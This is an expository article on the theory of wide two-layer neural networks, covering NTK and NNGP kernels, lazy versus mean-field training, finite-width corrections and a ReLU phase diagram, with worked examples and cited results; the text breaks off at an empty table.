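# Finite Width and Feature Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks: When Kernel Predictions Fail

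## Two-layer networks and their infinite-width descriptions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training tunes them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The two-layer network is the simplest kind that can represent curved relationships. Each of its hidden units turns the input into one number, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. The number of hidden units is the network's width, and the numbers they produce are its features.

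Finite networks are hard to analyse because each weight's effect on the error depends on all the others. Very wide networks are easier because sums over many random units approach averages, and theorists have used infinite width as a model of real networks since the 1990s. The two main versions of this model disagree about whether training changes the hidden features. In one, the features stay where they started, and the trained network is equivalent to a kernel method, an older kind of predictor that fits a weighted sum of fixed features. In the other, the features adapt to the data however wide the network is. Real networks fall between the two, depending on both their width and how far their weights move during training. The term "the infinite-width limit" makes it easy to confuse these two factors.

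### The network

The whole subject fits into one formula:

f(x) = m^(−γ) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x), with the sum running over the units i = 1, …, m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit i has d hidden weights, w_i, whose dot product with x is w_i·x, and one output weight, a_i. The activation function σ is fixed, and common choices are tanh, the error function erf (an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1) and ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The width m is the number of hidden units, and the exponent γ, between 1/2 and 1, sets how strongly the network scales down the sum over those units. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020) studied this family of networks in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*. Fixing one component of x at 1 gives each unit a constant offset (a bias), so biases need no extra notation.

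Training uses n examples, each an input x_j with a target y_j. Each step of gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that reduces the squared error, by an amount proportional to a learning rate η. The weights start as independent random numbers. In the calculations below, each a_i and each component of w_i initially has mean 0 and variance 1, and the norms of the inputs do not grow with d.

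### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′, so it measures how similar the two inputs are in those features. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ c_j K(x, x_j), where the coefficients c_j make f reproduce the training targets.

If each input x is a single number with the two features 1 and x, the kernel is K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and there are two training examples, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 2 with y = 4. The kernel predictor is f(x) = c_1K(x, 1) + c_2K(x, 2). Since K(1,1) = 2, K(1,2) = 3 and K(2,2) = 5, fitting both examples requires 2c_1 + 3c_2 = 1 and 3c_1 + 5c_2 = 4. The solution is c_1 = −7 and c_2 = 5, so f(x) = −7(1 + x) + 5(1 + 2x) = 3x − 2. This fits both examples exactly, but at x = 3 it predicts 7 when the true value is 9.

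A third example at x = 3 would not help, since no straight line passes through all three points. The method lacks the feature x², and kernel regression cannot create new features. Richer kernels have far more features, often infinitely many, but they have the same limitation. In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden features change during training in a way that depends on the data, and this change does not vanish as the network gets wider.

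### The NNGP kernel and the neural tangent kernel

When γ = 1/2, the output before training is a sum of m independent random terms divided by √m, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian random variable as m grows. The outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the untrained network becomes a Gaussian process. Its covariance is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over the random weights w. The inner product of the hidden features at x and x′, divided by m, converges to the same kernel.

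For some activations the average has a closed form. For erf it is

Q(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin( 2x·x′ / √((1 + 2x·x)(1 + 2x′·x′)) ).

Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, give the version with biases and general weight variances, which replaces x·x′ throughout with s_b² + s_w² x·x′/d. Here s_b² is the variance of the biases and s_w²/d is the variance of the hidden weights. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, x·x′ is 0.5 and Q is 0.216. For either input paired with itself, Q is 0.465.

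The NNGP kernel describes a network before training. For the training itself the relevant object is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at two inputs. It arises from the chain rule. A small step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the errors on the training examples, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Each change of a weight then alters the output at any other input x, in proportion to the gradient there. Adding up over all the weights gives

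df(x)/dt = η Σ (y_j − f(x_j)) Θ(x, x_j),

where Θ is the NTK and the sum runs over the training examples. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) get this in three lines and then list what makes it unwieldy: Θ depends on all the parameters, it changes as they change, and it is random because the starting weights are.

For the two-layer network the NTK has two parts, one from each layer of weights:

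Θ(x, x′) = m^(−2γ) Σ [ σ(w_i·x)σ(w_i·x′) + a_i² σ′(w_i·x)σ′(w_i·x′) x·x′ ],

with σ′ the slope of σ. At γ = 1/2 this is an average over m units. As m goes to infinity the first part converges to Q. The second converges to x·x′ times the average of σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x′), which for erf equals (4/π) / √((1 + 2x·x)(1 + 2x′·x′) − 4(x·x′)²). So the limit is an explicit function with no randomness left in it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for networks of any fixed depth, and proved in addition that the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training.

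With a constant kernel, the training equation is linear, and the trained network's prediction equals its random initial output plus the kernel regression, with kernel Θ, that corrects the initial errors on the training set. Suppose a very wide erf network starts with zero output and trains on two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with targets 1 and −1. A new input of length 1 is at 60 degrees to the first training input and perpendicular to the second. The NTK is 0.441 between the new input and the first, and 1.034 between the first and itself, so the prediction is 0.441/1.034, or about 0.43. If only the output weights trained, the kernel would be Q and the prediction would be 0.216/0.465, or about 0.47. The hidden weights therefore contribute in the NTK limit, but the architecture and the random starting distribution determine the form of their contribution before training begins.

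### Why the output scale decides the outcome

The NTK result holds at γ = 1/2. Counting powers of m, with d and n fixed and constants ignored, is enough to show the effect of other exponents.

1. The output's gradient with respect to any single weight carries a factor m^(−γ). For the hidden weights of unit i it is m^(−γ) a_i σ′(w_i·x) x.
2. The NTK adds up products of two such gradients over m units, so its size is m × m^(−2γ) = m^(1−2γ).
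3. The output therefore changes at speed η m^(1−2γ). For training to take the same time at every width, the learning rate has to be η = m^(2γ−1).
4. With that learning rate, each hidden weight moves by about η m^(−γ) = m^(γ−1).

As a check, if each of the m units moves by m^(γ−1) and the sum is multiplied by m^(−γ), the output changes by m × m^(γ−1) × m^(−γ) = 1 for every γ. The exponent determines whether that change comes from many tiny coordinated shifts or from substantial ones.

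| γ | Learning rate, m = 100 / 10,000 | Movement of each hidden weight, m = 100 / 10,000 | Size of the initial output, m = 100 / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 1 / 1 |
| 3/4 | 10 / 100 | 0.32 / 0.1 | 0.32 / 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 / 10,000 | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.01 |

At γ = 1/2, widening the network from 100 to 10,000 units cuts the movement of each weight tenfold, and in the infinite-width limit the weights do not move at all. This is the lazy regime (or kernel regime), in which the weights move so little that the NTK stays almost constant. At γ = 1, the mean-field scaling, each weight moves by an amount of order one at either width, so the features change too. The learning-rate column also matters, because a network with γ = 1 and a learning rate of 1 has an NTK of size 1/m. At m = 10,000, it would need about 10,000 times as long to train as the same network with the learning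 rate set properly.

Yu and Spiliopoulos train on one example at a time, with a step size proportional to m^(2γ−2) and a number of steps proportional to m, so the product is again proportional to m^(2γ−1). Their theorems confirm the counting argument for smooth, bounded activations. For 1/2 ≤ γ < 1, as m goes to infinity, the distribution of weights across the units stays at its initial value and the output follows the fixed-kernel equation. Training at γ = 3/4 is therefore also lazy, with the same limiting kernel as at γ = 1/2, though the network approaches this limit more slowly as m grows. The initial output stays random at infinite width when γ = 1/2, but shrinks to zero for larger γ.

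At γ = 1, the output is the average of a_i σ(w_i·x) over the units, so it depends only on the distribution of the pairs (a, w). Each unit follows its own gradient, and the other units affect it only through the network's current errors. In the limit of large m, the distribution follows a deterministic partial differential equation. The output still obeys an equation of the NTK form, but the kernel changes during training because it is an average over the current distribution, whereas the lazy limit uses the initial one.

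According to the literature survey in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), the main advantage of the mean-field limit is feature learning, and its main drawback is that an evolving distribution is much harder to handle than a kernel machine. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) reports that convergence results for the mean-field dynamics are mostly qualitative and lack explicit rates.

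### Width and movement are separate quantities

The exponent ties the output scale to the width, but the two can be chosen independently. If the factor in front of the sum is α/√m, with α a free number, the features move by about 1/(α√m) while the output changes by an amount of order one. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) derives this scaling. With 10,000 units and α = 1, the movement is 0.01, which is lazy. At the same width, α = 0.01 gives exactly the mean-field scaling, and the movement is 1. A network with 100 units and α = 10 also moves by 0.01, so it is as lazy as the first at a hundredth of the width. The crossover lies where α is about 1/√m, and *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports the same boundary in deep networks.

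Infinite width therefore rules out feature learning only when the output scale shrinks more slowly than 1/m. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training does not require large width. If the output of a smooth parametric model starts at zero and is multiplied by α, then over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and the model stays within a distance proportional to 1/α of its linear approximation around the starting point. For two-layer networks, their criterion is that training becomes lazy if m times the output factor goes to infinity. With an output factor of m^(−γ), this product is m^(1−γ), so the boundary is at γ = 1, as in the counting argument.

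In one illustration, a small ReLU network was trained on two-dimensional data generated by another network with three hidden units. When the initial weights were small, the hidden weights moved to align with the directions of those three units. When the initial weights were large, the hidden weights barely moved. Both runs reached nearly zero training error, but only the one with small initial weights recovered the structure that generated the data.

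Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, explains why γ should not exceed 1 with a scaling argument on a three-layer linear network, following rigorous proofs by Yang and Hu. The change in the whole vector of hidden features grows as m^r, where Karkada calls r the richness and r = γ − 1/2 in the two-layer notation. The feature vector has norm about √m, so its relative change is m^(r−1/2), which goes to zero for every r below 1/2. Above 1/2, the updated weights amplify the gradients and training becomes unstable. At finite width, behaviour varies smoothly with r up to 1/2, while at infinite width there is a jump and only r = 1/2 avoids the lazy regime. An experiment that widens a network at fixed α therefore changes two things at once, because the network also becomes lazier.

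Finite width has two effects, which are clearest at γ = 1/2, where the infinite network is exactly lazy. First, the weights move a little, so the kernel can change during training. Second, the initial kernel is an average over finitely many random units, so it differs from the infinite-width kernel, and from one random start to the next, by roughly 1/√m (about 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000). Rescaling the output does not change this second effect. The network with 100 units and α = 10 hardly learns any features, yet its frozen kernel is off by about 10%. With 10,000 units and α = 0.01, the kernel starts within about 1% of the prediction and then moves away from it. Both networks can miss the infinite-width kernel's predictions, but for unrelated reasons, so a gap in test error alone is not enough to identify the cause. Karkada notes that earlier work conjectured that finite-width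 corrections are the source of feature learning in practical networks, and lists richness as a distinct mechanism.

All of this assumes that the number of samples n stays fixed while the width m grows. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning instead take both to infinity at a fixed ratio, a limit in which the features can also adapt to the data.

### How the limits arose, and what the NTK limit implies

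The kernel description came first. Kothapalli and Tirer trace the Gaussian-process limit to Radford Neal's 1995 work and the erf formula to Williams in 1996, both for untrained networks. Theories of training followed in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) introduced the mean-field description in April in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos published another in May. Jacot and colleagues published the NTK in June, and by December Chizat and colleagues had traced its constancy during training to a choice of scale.

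Theorists still argue over how much the NTK limit explains. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* (July 2026) make the usual objection that a theory in which hidden representations stay near their starting point "cannot be the crux of deep learning." The mathematics behind the limit is now well established, however. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a convergence proof for two-layer tanh networks with γ = 1/2 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof assumes that the infinite-width NTK matrix on the training inputs has smallest eigenvalue at least λ > 0, and that the network is wide enough. Under these assumptions, with high probability over the random initialization, the squared training error falls at least as fast as e^(−λt/2), and no unit moves by more than a constant divided by √m.

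For 16 training points in 8 dimensions, the theorem requires 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion units, and for 32 points in 16 dimensions, at least 10 quadrillion. These widths are sufficient, but the proof doesn't show that they are necessary, so a network of 10,000 units may well train lazily even though the theorem doesn't cover it. The guarantee also applies only to training error. How well the network predicts on new inputs depends on how well the fixed kernel suits the task.

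St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) offer a more contested reading in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They think "lazy" understates how much hidden features change in the infinite-width limit. They build on a remark by Jacot and colleagues that individual hidden activations change less as the network widens, while their collective change stays significant. In their experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers on text at widths of 10,000 and 30,000. The last hidden layer as a whole moved by 4.9 at the smaller width and 10.6 at the larger, while the largest change in any single unit was about 0.1 at both widths. They also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden features changes during training with probability 1, even as the width goes to infinity.

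The scaling argument already explains much of this. At γ = 1/2, each of the m units moves by 1/√m, so the whole feature vector moves by an amount of order one, which does not vanish as m grows. But the vector's length is about √m, so its relative change does vanish. The change in the inner product also vanishes after dividing by m, as in the NNGP kernel. The experiment is weak evidence about the limit in any case, because the largest single-unit change rose with width, from 0.096 to 0.138, although it should fall according to the theory. For networks with one hidden layer, St-Arnaud and colleagues accept the standard conclusion that the hidden features stay random and fixed in the NTK limit.

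Their other point, that fixed features do not imply poor predictions, is easier to accept. They cite experiments in which NTK regression often outperformed finite-width networks, though conventional convolutional networks usually beat it.

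## Theorems and expansions on how far a network departs from its limit

A finite network behaves like kernel regression as long as its parameter gradients stay close to their starting values. Chizat and colleagues reduce this requirement to a single ratio that can be computed for any smooth model from its starting weights alone. For two-layer networks, the ratio also explains why widening has different effects at γ = 1/2 and γ = 1.

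### The lazy-training criterion

Let h(w) be the vector of outputs on the training inputs at weights w, and let y be the vector of targets. The criterion uses three quantities at the starting weights: the distance to the targets, R = ‖h(w) − y‖; the size G of the first derivative of h with respect to the weights; and the size H of the second derivative, which is the model's curvature. G² is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the training inputs.

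One small step of gradient descent on the loss R²/2 has two effects.

1. The gradient of the loss has norm about GR, so the loss falls by about ηG²R². That is a fraction 2ηG² of its value.
2. The weights move by about ηGR, so the first derivative of h changes by at most ηGRH. That is a fraction ηRH of its size.

Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the first derivative changes much, so ηRH has to be far smaller than 2ηG². The learning rate cancels, and without the factor of 2 the condition is

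κ = RH/G² ≪ 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some models train lazily even when κ is large.

Multiplying the output by α multiplies G and H by α, so κ becomes RH/(αG²), where G and H are the unscaled values. It falls as 1/α, provided that R does not grow. A nonzero initial output grows with α, and R grows with it, so κ levels off at a constant. This is why theorems on lazy training usually assume an initial output of zero. Experimenters can get a zero output by giving the network pairs of identical hidden units with opposite output weights, or by subtracting the initial output from the model. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all the initial weights quadruples the output, so it has the same effect on κ as multiplying α by four.

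For a two-layer network with output factor c = m^(−γ), each ingredient is easy to estimate. G² is about c²m, because the squared gradients of the m units add up. H is only about c, because no second derivative mixes the weights of two different units, so the curvature of the whole network is that of its most curved unit. R is at most the size of the starting output, about c√m, plus the size of the targets, which is of order one. Together these give

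κ ≲ (c√m + 1) c/(c²m) = 1/√m + 1/(cm).

The second term is m^(γ−1), the distance each hidden weight moves in the counting argument, so the ratio also puts the boundary at γ = 1. Width makes a network lazy because gradients add up across units but curvature does not.

A small example shows what κ means for the kernel. Take a linear activation and one training input of length 1 with target y, and let w_i be the component of unit i's hidden weights along that input. Then f = c Σ a_i w_i, and the NTK at the training input is Θ = c² Σ (a_i² + w_i²). During training a_i changes at rate ηc(y − f)w_i and w_i at rate ηc(y − f)a_i. Θ therefore changes at rate 4ηc²(y − f)f, while f changes at rate η(y − f)Θ. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating from a starting output of zero gives

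Θ² = Θ_0² + 4c²f²,

where Θ_0 is the starting value. Here κ is cy/Θ_0, so by the time the network fits its target the kernel has grown by a factor of √(1 + 4κ²). At κ = 0.1 it grows by 2%, at κ = 1 it more than doubles, and at κ = 10 it grows twentyfold.

With many training examples, the length of training matters too. Chizat and colleagues prove that after K steps of gradient descent, the gap between the model and its linear approximation is at most about K²κ, as a fraction of the initial error. Here κ is computed with worst-case derivatives near the starting point instead of G and H. If κ is one in a million, the gap is at most about 1% after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps the bound is about as large as the initial error. The dependence on K disappears if the model has enough weights to fit any targets close to its starting output. If it has too few, training with large α still converges,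 but only to a local minimum, and weights farther from the start may be better.

### Why the NTK changes by order 1/m

At γ = 1/2, the small linear network has c² = 1/m and Θ_0 close to 2. After training, its kernel is √(4 + 4y²/m), or about 2 + y²/m. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, but the kernel changes by an amount on the order of 1/m.

The same thing happens with curved activations, because the weights' effects on the kernel mostly cancel. With one training example x and error r = y − f(x), the hidden weights of unit i move along x at a rate proportional to r a_i σ′(w_i·x)/√m, so the unit's contribution to the kernel, σ(w_i·x)², changes at a rate proportional to a_i/√m. The output weights a_i start with random signs, so averaging these changes over the m units gives another factor of about 1/√m, and the kernel changes at a rate of about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. Changes in the other part of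 the NTK, a_i²σ′(w_i·x)², are proportional to a_i or a_i³ and cancel in the same way.

The cancellation weakens as training goes on, because a_i drifts by an amount proportional to r σ(w_i·x)/√m. This drift depends on the unit's activation in the same way for every unit, so it does not average out, and it adds a systematic change to the kernel, also of order 1/m.

At γ = 1/2, feature learning changes the kernel of a 10,000-unit network trained on a few examples by roughly 0.01%, a hundredth of the other finite-width effect, the error from random initialization. Averaging over many initializations removes this error, because the average initial NTK of a two-layer network equals the infinite-width NTK at any width.

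Two groups established the 1/m rate in September 2019. Numerical experiments had already suggested it, but the best proven bound was 1/√m. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, treated networks of any fixed depth with smooth activations. They wrote training as an infinite chain of equations. The NTK, a function of two inputs, determines how the outputs change. A function K_3 of three inputs determines how the NTK changes, a function K_4 of four inputs determines how K_3 changes, and so on. The training errors enter every equation.

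At initialization, K_3 is of order 1/m and has no systematic part, while K_4 is of order 1/m and m·K_4 approaches a definite value. K_3 corresponds to the random changes in the two-layer calculation and K_4 to the systematic ones. K_6 is of order 1/m². The resulting bound on the NTK's rate of change at time t is (1 + t)/m, up to logarithms of m, and it holds for times up to a power of m with exponent below 1/2. The proof also assumes that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent, which rules out data with very few dimensions.

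The later functions in the chain are so small that Huang and Yau could cut the chain off and still predict the training. Freezing the NTK at its random starting value is accurate until the end of training if m is much larger than n^(7/2), and keeping K_3 as well lowers this threshold to n³. They also prove that the training error falls exponentially if m exceeds a constant times (n/λ)³, again up to logarithms, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting NTK matrix. The previous requirement grew as n⁴, but even (n/λ)³ is a billion units for 1,000 examples and λ = 1.

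Huang and Yau suggest that convolutional networks outperform their own NTK by 5–6% in accuracy likely because the NTK changes at finite width. Their theorem does not test this explanation, because it applies to a scaling in which the change vanishes as networks widen. It therefore cannot separate the effect of finite width from that of output scale, which Chizat and colleagues consider the cause.

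Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, reached the same rate by averaging over random starting weights. Their method counts powers of m in averages of products of the output and its derivatives. Two factors in a product belong to the same cluster if they contain derivatives with respect to a shared weight, summed over all weights. If a product has k factors, E clusters of even size and O clusters of odd size, its average is at most of order m^(E + O/2 − k/2). The rate of change of the NTK involves products of four factors, three in one cluster and one on its own, so E = 0, O = 2 and k = 4, and the exponent is −1.

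This rule is a conjecture for deep networks in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari prove it for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. For networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, they measured exponents of −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 with linear, ReLU and tanh activations. They also trained networks on two classes of MNIST handwritten digits, and the mean change of the NTK fitted 1/m. To get from the initial rate of change to the change after a fixed training time, they assume that the kernel can be expanded in a power series in time and that the large-m limit can be taken term by term. Under these assumptions, they also derive an explicit formula for the first correction to infinite-width training in terms of the initial values of K_3 and K_4.

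### Convergence to the mean-field limit

At γ = 1 the limit is a distribution of weights that evolves during training, and the question is how many units a network needs to follow it. The m units act like a sample from that distribution, so sampling error alone should be about 1/√m. Training adds further error because each step has a finite size ε and uses a single random example.

Mei and colleagues gave the first explicit bound in 2018, for bounded activations and a fresh example at every step. Over a training time T, which takes T/ε steps, the test error of the network differs from that of the limit by at most a constant times

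e^(CT) √(max(1/m, ε)) √(d + log(m/ε)),

with high probability, where C depends on the activation and the data distribution. The network therefore needs many more units than input dimensions, as well as steps much smaller than 1/d.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, separated the errors due to width from those due to step size. When the output weights stay fixed and only the hidden weights train, their bound is a constant times

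e^(KT) √(log m / m) + e^(KT) √(ε(d + log m)),

where K plays the role of C. The input dimension no longer appears next to the width. With d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, and with constants and step-size errors left out, √(d/m) is 0.32 while √(log m / m) is 0.03. The steps still have to be much smaller than 1/d, so training still uses many more than d examples.

"Dimension-free" therefore describes only the width, and only when K and T do not grow with d. At K = 1 and T = 5, the exponential factor is about 148. If the output weights train too, the exponent becomes KT³, and the factor at the same K and T is about 10^54. In 2018 Mei and colleagues did not expect to improve the exponential in general, since their setting includes unstable dynamics, in which small differences grow. The 2019 bounds also depend on d when the algorithm adds random noise to the weights at each step and trains the output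 weights. The proof then again requires m to be much larger than d, because the output weights are harder to control.

Simulations suggest that real networks follow the limit much more closely than these bounds guarantee. One 2018 test trained a ReLU network with 800 units to separate two classes of 320-dimensional Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and differed in variance only along 60 unknown directions. The test error followed the limiting equation's prediction, including long plateaus, although m was only 2.5 times d. In another test, with an activation that first falls and then rises, training ended with a low error from one initial weight scale and a high error from another. The equation predicted both outcomes, so a network that stays close to its mean-field limit can still reach a poor solution.

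The 2019 paper also connects the two limits. With an output factor of α/m, an infinitely wide network stays within a constant times d^(3/2)t²/α of its linear approximation at time t, where time is measured in units that keep the speed of learning fixed as α grows. The network therefore shows kernel behaviour early in training and mean-field dynamics later. NTK scaling corresponds to α = √m, which suggests that a width well above t⁴d³ is enough for lazy training. At t = 1 and d = 100, this threshold is a million units. It is only a rough guide because it applies an infinite-width theorem at finite m.

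### Expanding around the feature-learning limit

Huang and Yau, and Dyer and Gur-Ari, correct a limit in which features are frozen, so their corrections must account for both finite-width noise and feature movement. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) starts instead from a limit in which the features move. It uses an output factor of 1/(gm), where g sets the strength of feature learning, and a learning rate of g²m. At any fixed g, the features move by an amount that does not depend on the width, and the only small quantity is 1/m.

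The expansion describes the history of the kernels and predictions throughout training. Over random starting weights, the probability of any particular history is proportional to e^(mS), where the function S does not depend on m. As m grows, the probability concentrates on the history that maximises S, which is the infinite-width limit. At finite width, each quantity fluctuates around that history by about 1/√m, and the curvature of S at its maximum determines the size of the fluctuations. Averages over many networks differ from the limit by about 1/m. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the derivation as being at a physics level of rigour and do not offer it as a formal proof.

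In the lazy case with one training example, the training error at time t is y e^(−Θt), so a network whose starting kernel differs from Θ by δ has an error that is off by about δ t y e^(−Θt). If the variance of the kernel is V/m, the variance of the error is about (V/m) t² y² e^(−2Θt). This variance peaks at t = 1/Θ and then decays to zero as every network fits the example, but predictions on new inputs keep some of their variance.

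Feature learning reduces this noise. In the small linear network, with the learning rate included in the kernel, the kernel starts near 2 and ends at 2√(1 + g²y²). Training shrinks a random error in the starting kernel by a factor of √(1 + g²y²), and its variance by a factor of 1 + g²y². The variance halves when gy = 1 and falls tenfold when gy = 3. This happens because a network with an unusually small kernel learns slowly, so its error stays large for longer and its weights move more.

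Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern in 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 trained on one example. With stronger feature learning, the variance of the kernel rose for a while and then settled at a lower value, and predictions on a test input varied less between networks. So a network that learns features can be closer to its own infinite-width limit than a lazy network of the same width is to the NTK limit.

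Another experiment trained linear networks of width 500 on one example with a large learning rate η. If feature learning is strong enough, the kernel rises to 2/η, the threshold of instability for gradient descent, and then oscillates around it. The infinite-width equations capture this behaviour, and the variance between networks keeps falling after the kernel reaches the threshold. Large learning rates can therefore change the kernel substantially even at infinite width.

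More training examples make finite-width effects worse. When a linear two-layer network is trained on n perpendicular inputs of equal length, the average prediction shifts by order 1/m regardless of n, but the variance of the training error grows as n/m. Each example adds a direction in which the random starting weights produce errors, even if the total size of the targets stays the same. When n approaches m, the leading correction no longer describes the networks. If training uses each example only once, the variance grows as d/m instead.

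### A phase diagram for ReLU networks

The exponent γ describes only networks whose two layers start with weights of similar size. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lets the layers start at different scales. Let s_a and s_w be the initial standard deviations of the output and hidden weights, and c the output factor, as before. The horizontal axis of the phase diagram is the exponent γ in c s_a s_w = m^(−γ), and the vertical axis is the exponent γ′ in s_a/s_w = m^(−γ′). If both layers start with standard deviation 1, γ has its earlier meaning and γ′ is 0. A positive γ′ means that the output weights start smaller than the hidden weights.

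Two axes are enough because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Any of these networks is therefore equivalent to one with unit-variance weights and output factor c s_a s_w, in which the ratio s_a/s_w sets how much the two layers' learning speeds differ.

Luo and colleagues classify networks by how far the hidden weights move relative to their initial size as m goes to infinity. This relative movement goes to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one in the critical regime, and grows without limit in the condensed regime. The boundary depends on how large an output the network can produce without moving its hidden weights much.

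1. With all weights near their starting values, the output can reach about m c s_a s_w = m^(1−γ). If γ ≤ 1, this is enough to fit targets of order one, and the hidden weights can stay put.
2. If the output weights start smaller than the hidden weights, they can grow to nearly the size of the hidden weights while the hidden weights barely move. This raises the possible output to about m^(1−γ+γ′), which is large enough if γ′ > γ − 1.

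The linear regime is therefore γ < 1 when γ′ ≤ 0, and γ < 1 + γ′ when γ′ > 0. When 1 ≤ γ < 1 + γ′, the output weights may grow to many times their initial size while the hidden features stay essentially random.

Luo and colleagues tested the boundary on four data points on a line, using widths from 1,000 to 40,000 and γ′ = 0. The relative movement of the hidden weights scaled as m^(−0.506) at γ = 0.5, m^(0.007) at γ = 1 and m^(0.372) at γ = 1.75. The counting argument predicts exponents of −0.5 and 0 for the first two. At γ = 1.75, the weights have to grow by a large factor to fit the data. If both layers grow by a factor s, the output is m^(1−γ)s², which reaches order one when s = m^((γ−1)/2). That gives an exponent of 0.375, close to the measured 0.372.

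The trained functions also differed. The network of width 1,000 joined the four points with a jagged curve at γ = 0.5 and a smooth curve at γ = 1. At γ = 1.75 the fit was close to straight segments between the points, and the units that contributed most to the output had gathered at a few orientations. Luo and colleagues call this condensation. It is an extreme form of feature learning, in which a network of 1,000 units uses only a few distinct features.

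They also place the He, LeCun and Xavier initialisation schemes on the diagram. These common defaults set the spread of the starting weights from the layer sizes and use no separate output factor.

| Starting scheme | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK scaling | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| He, LeCun | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| Xavier | 1 | 0 | critical |
| Mean-field scaling | 1 | 0 | critical |

### What fixed data leaves out

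In the last table, the He and Xavier schemes end up in different regimes as m goes to infinity with d fixed. The He scheme gives the hidden weights a variance of 2/d, while the Xavier scheme gives them 2/(m + d), which shrinks as m grows. But a network with 100 units and the 784 inputs of an MNIST image is far from that limit. Its initial hidden weights under the two schemes differ in scale by only 6%, and its output weights by less than 1%, so the two networks should train almost identically. The diagram describes what happens as a network widens, so a single network of moderate width has no definite position on it.

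The convergence theorems include n and d, but their widths, like those in Zhu's computer-checked proof, are only sufficient. Huang and Yau's formula also contains λ, which depends on the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues, discussing earlier lower bounds on λ, point out that it can fall towards zero as a dataset grows, so the required width may increase faster than n³. The mean-field bounds assume a fresh example at every step, so they do not cover networks that pass over a fixed set of n examples many times, as most networks do in training.

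Bordelon and Pehlevan's n/m estimate is the best guide to where the departure begins, because it gives the size of the error rather than just an upper limit. However, it comes from linear networks on perpendicular inputs, and finite-width effects can appear at smaller n on other tasks. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* reports them in ReLU networks on polynomial regression once n is about √m. Bordelon and Pehlevan's expansion also fails when n is comparable to m, and they leave open whether a limit in which n and m grow together could describe networks that learn features.

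## Small networks whose training can be solved at any width

Expansions in powers of 1/m are useful only while the corrections stay small, and at large learning rates the corrections grow too large. A two-layer network with a linear activation is simple enough that its training can be analyzed without an expansion. Its output is linear in the input, but its training is nonlinear because the two layers' weights multiply each other. It can therefore train lazily or learn features, depending on its scale and learning rate.

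### One example and large steps

The smallest case has a single training example, x = 1 with target 0. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) write the output as f = u·v/√m, where u_i and v_i are the hidden and output weights of unit i, and the loss as f²/2. This is the small linear network again, with c = 1/√m, so its NTK is the single number λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which starts near 2 and also measures the loss's curvature.

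A step of gradient descent replaces u with u − (ηf/√m)v and v with v − (ηf/√m)u. Multiplying out the new u·v/√m gives the old f, a term −ηλf and a term (η²f²/m)f, so

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/m).

In the new ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², the cross terms add up to −4ηf² and the squared terms to η²f²λ. Dividing by m gives

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

Both equations are exact at every width, and neither contains any individual weight. As long as f²/m is small, λ barely changes and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ. The rest of training depends on the learning rate and the starting curvature λ_0.

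- If η < 2/λ_0, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The output shrinks to zero before λ can change, so training is lazy.
- If η is between 2/λ_0 and 4/λ_0, f changes sign at every step and grows. The factor ηλ − 4 is negative, so λ falls, and it falls faster as f² grows. Once λ is below 2/η, f shrinks and training converges.
- If η > 4/λ_0, λ rises along with f, and both diverge.

Lewkowycz and colleagues call the middle case the catapult phase. The table shows an example that starts at f = 1 and λ = 2, with η = 1.5.

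| Step | f, m = 100 | λ, m = 100 | f, m = 10,000 | λ, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
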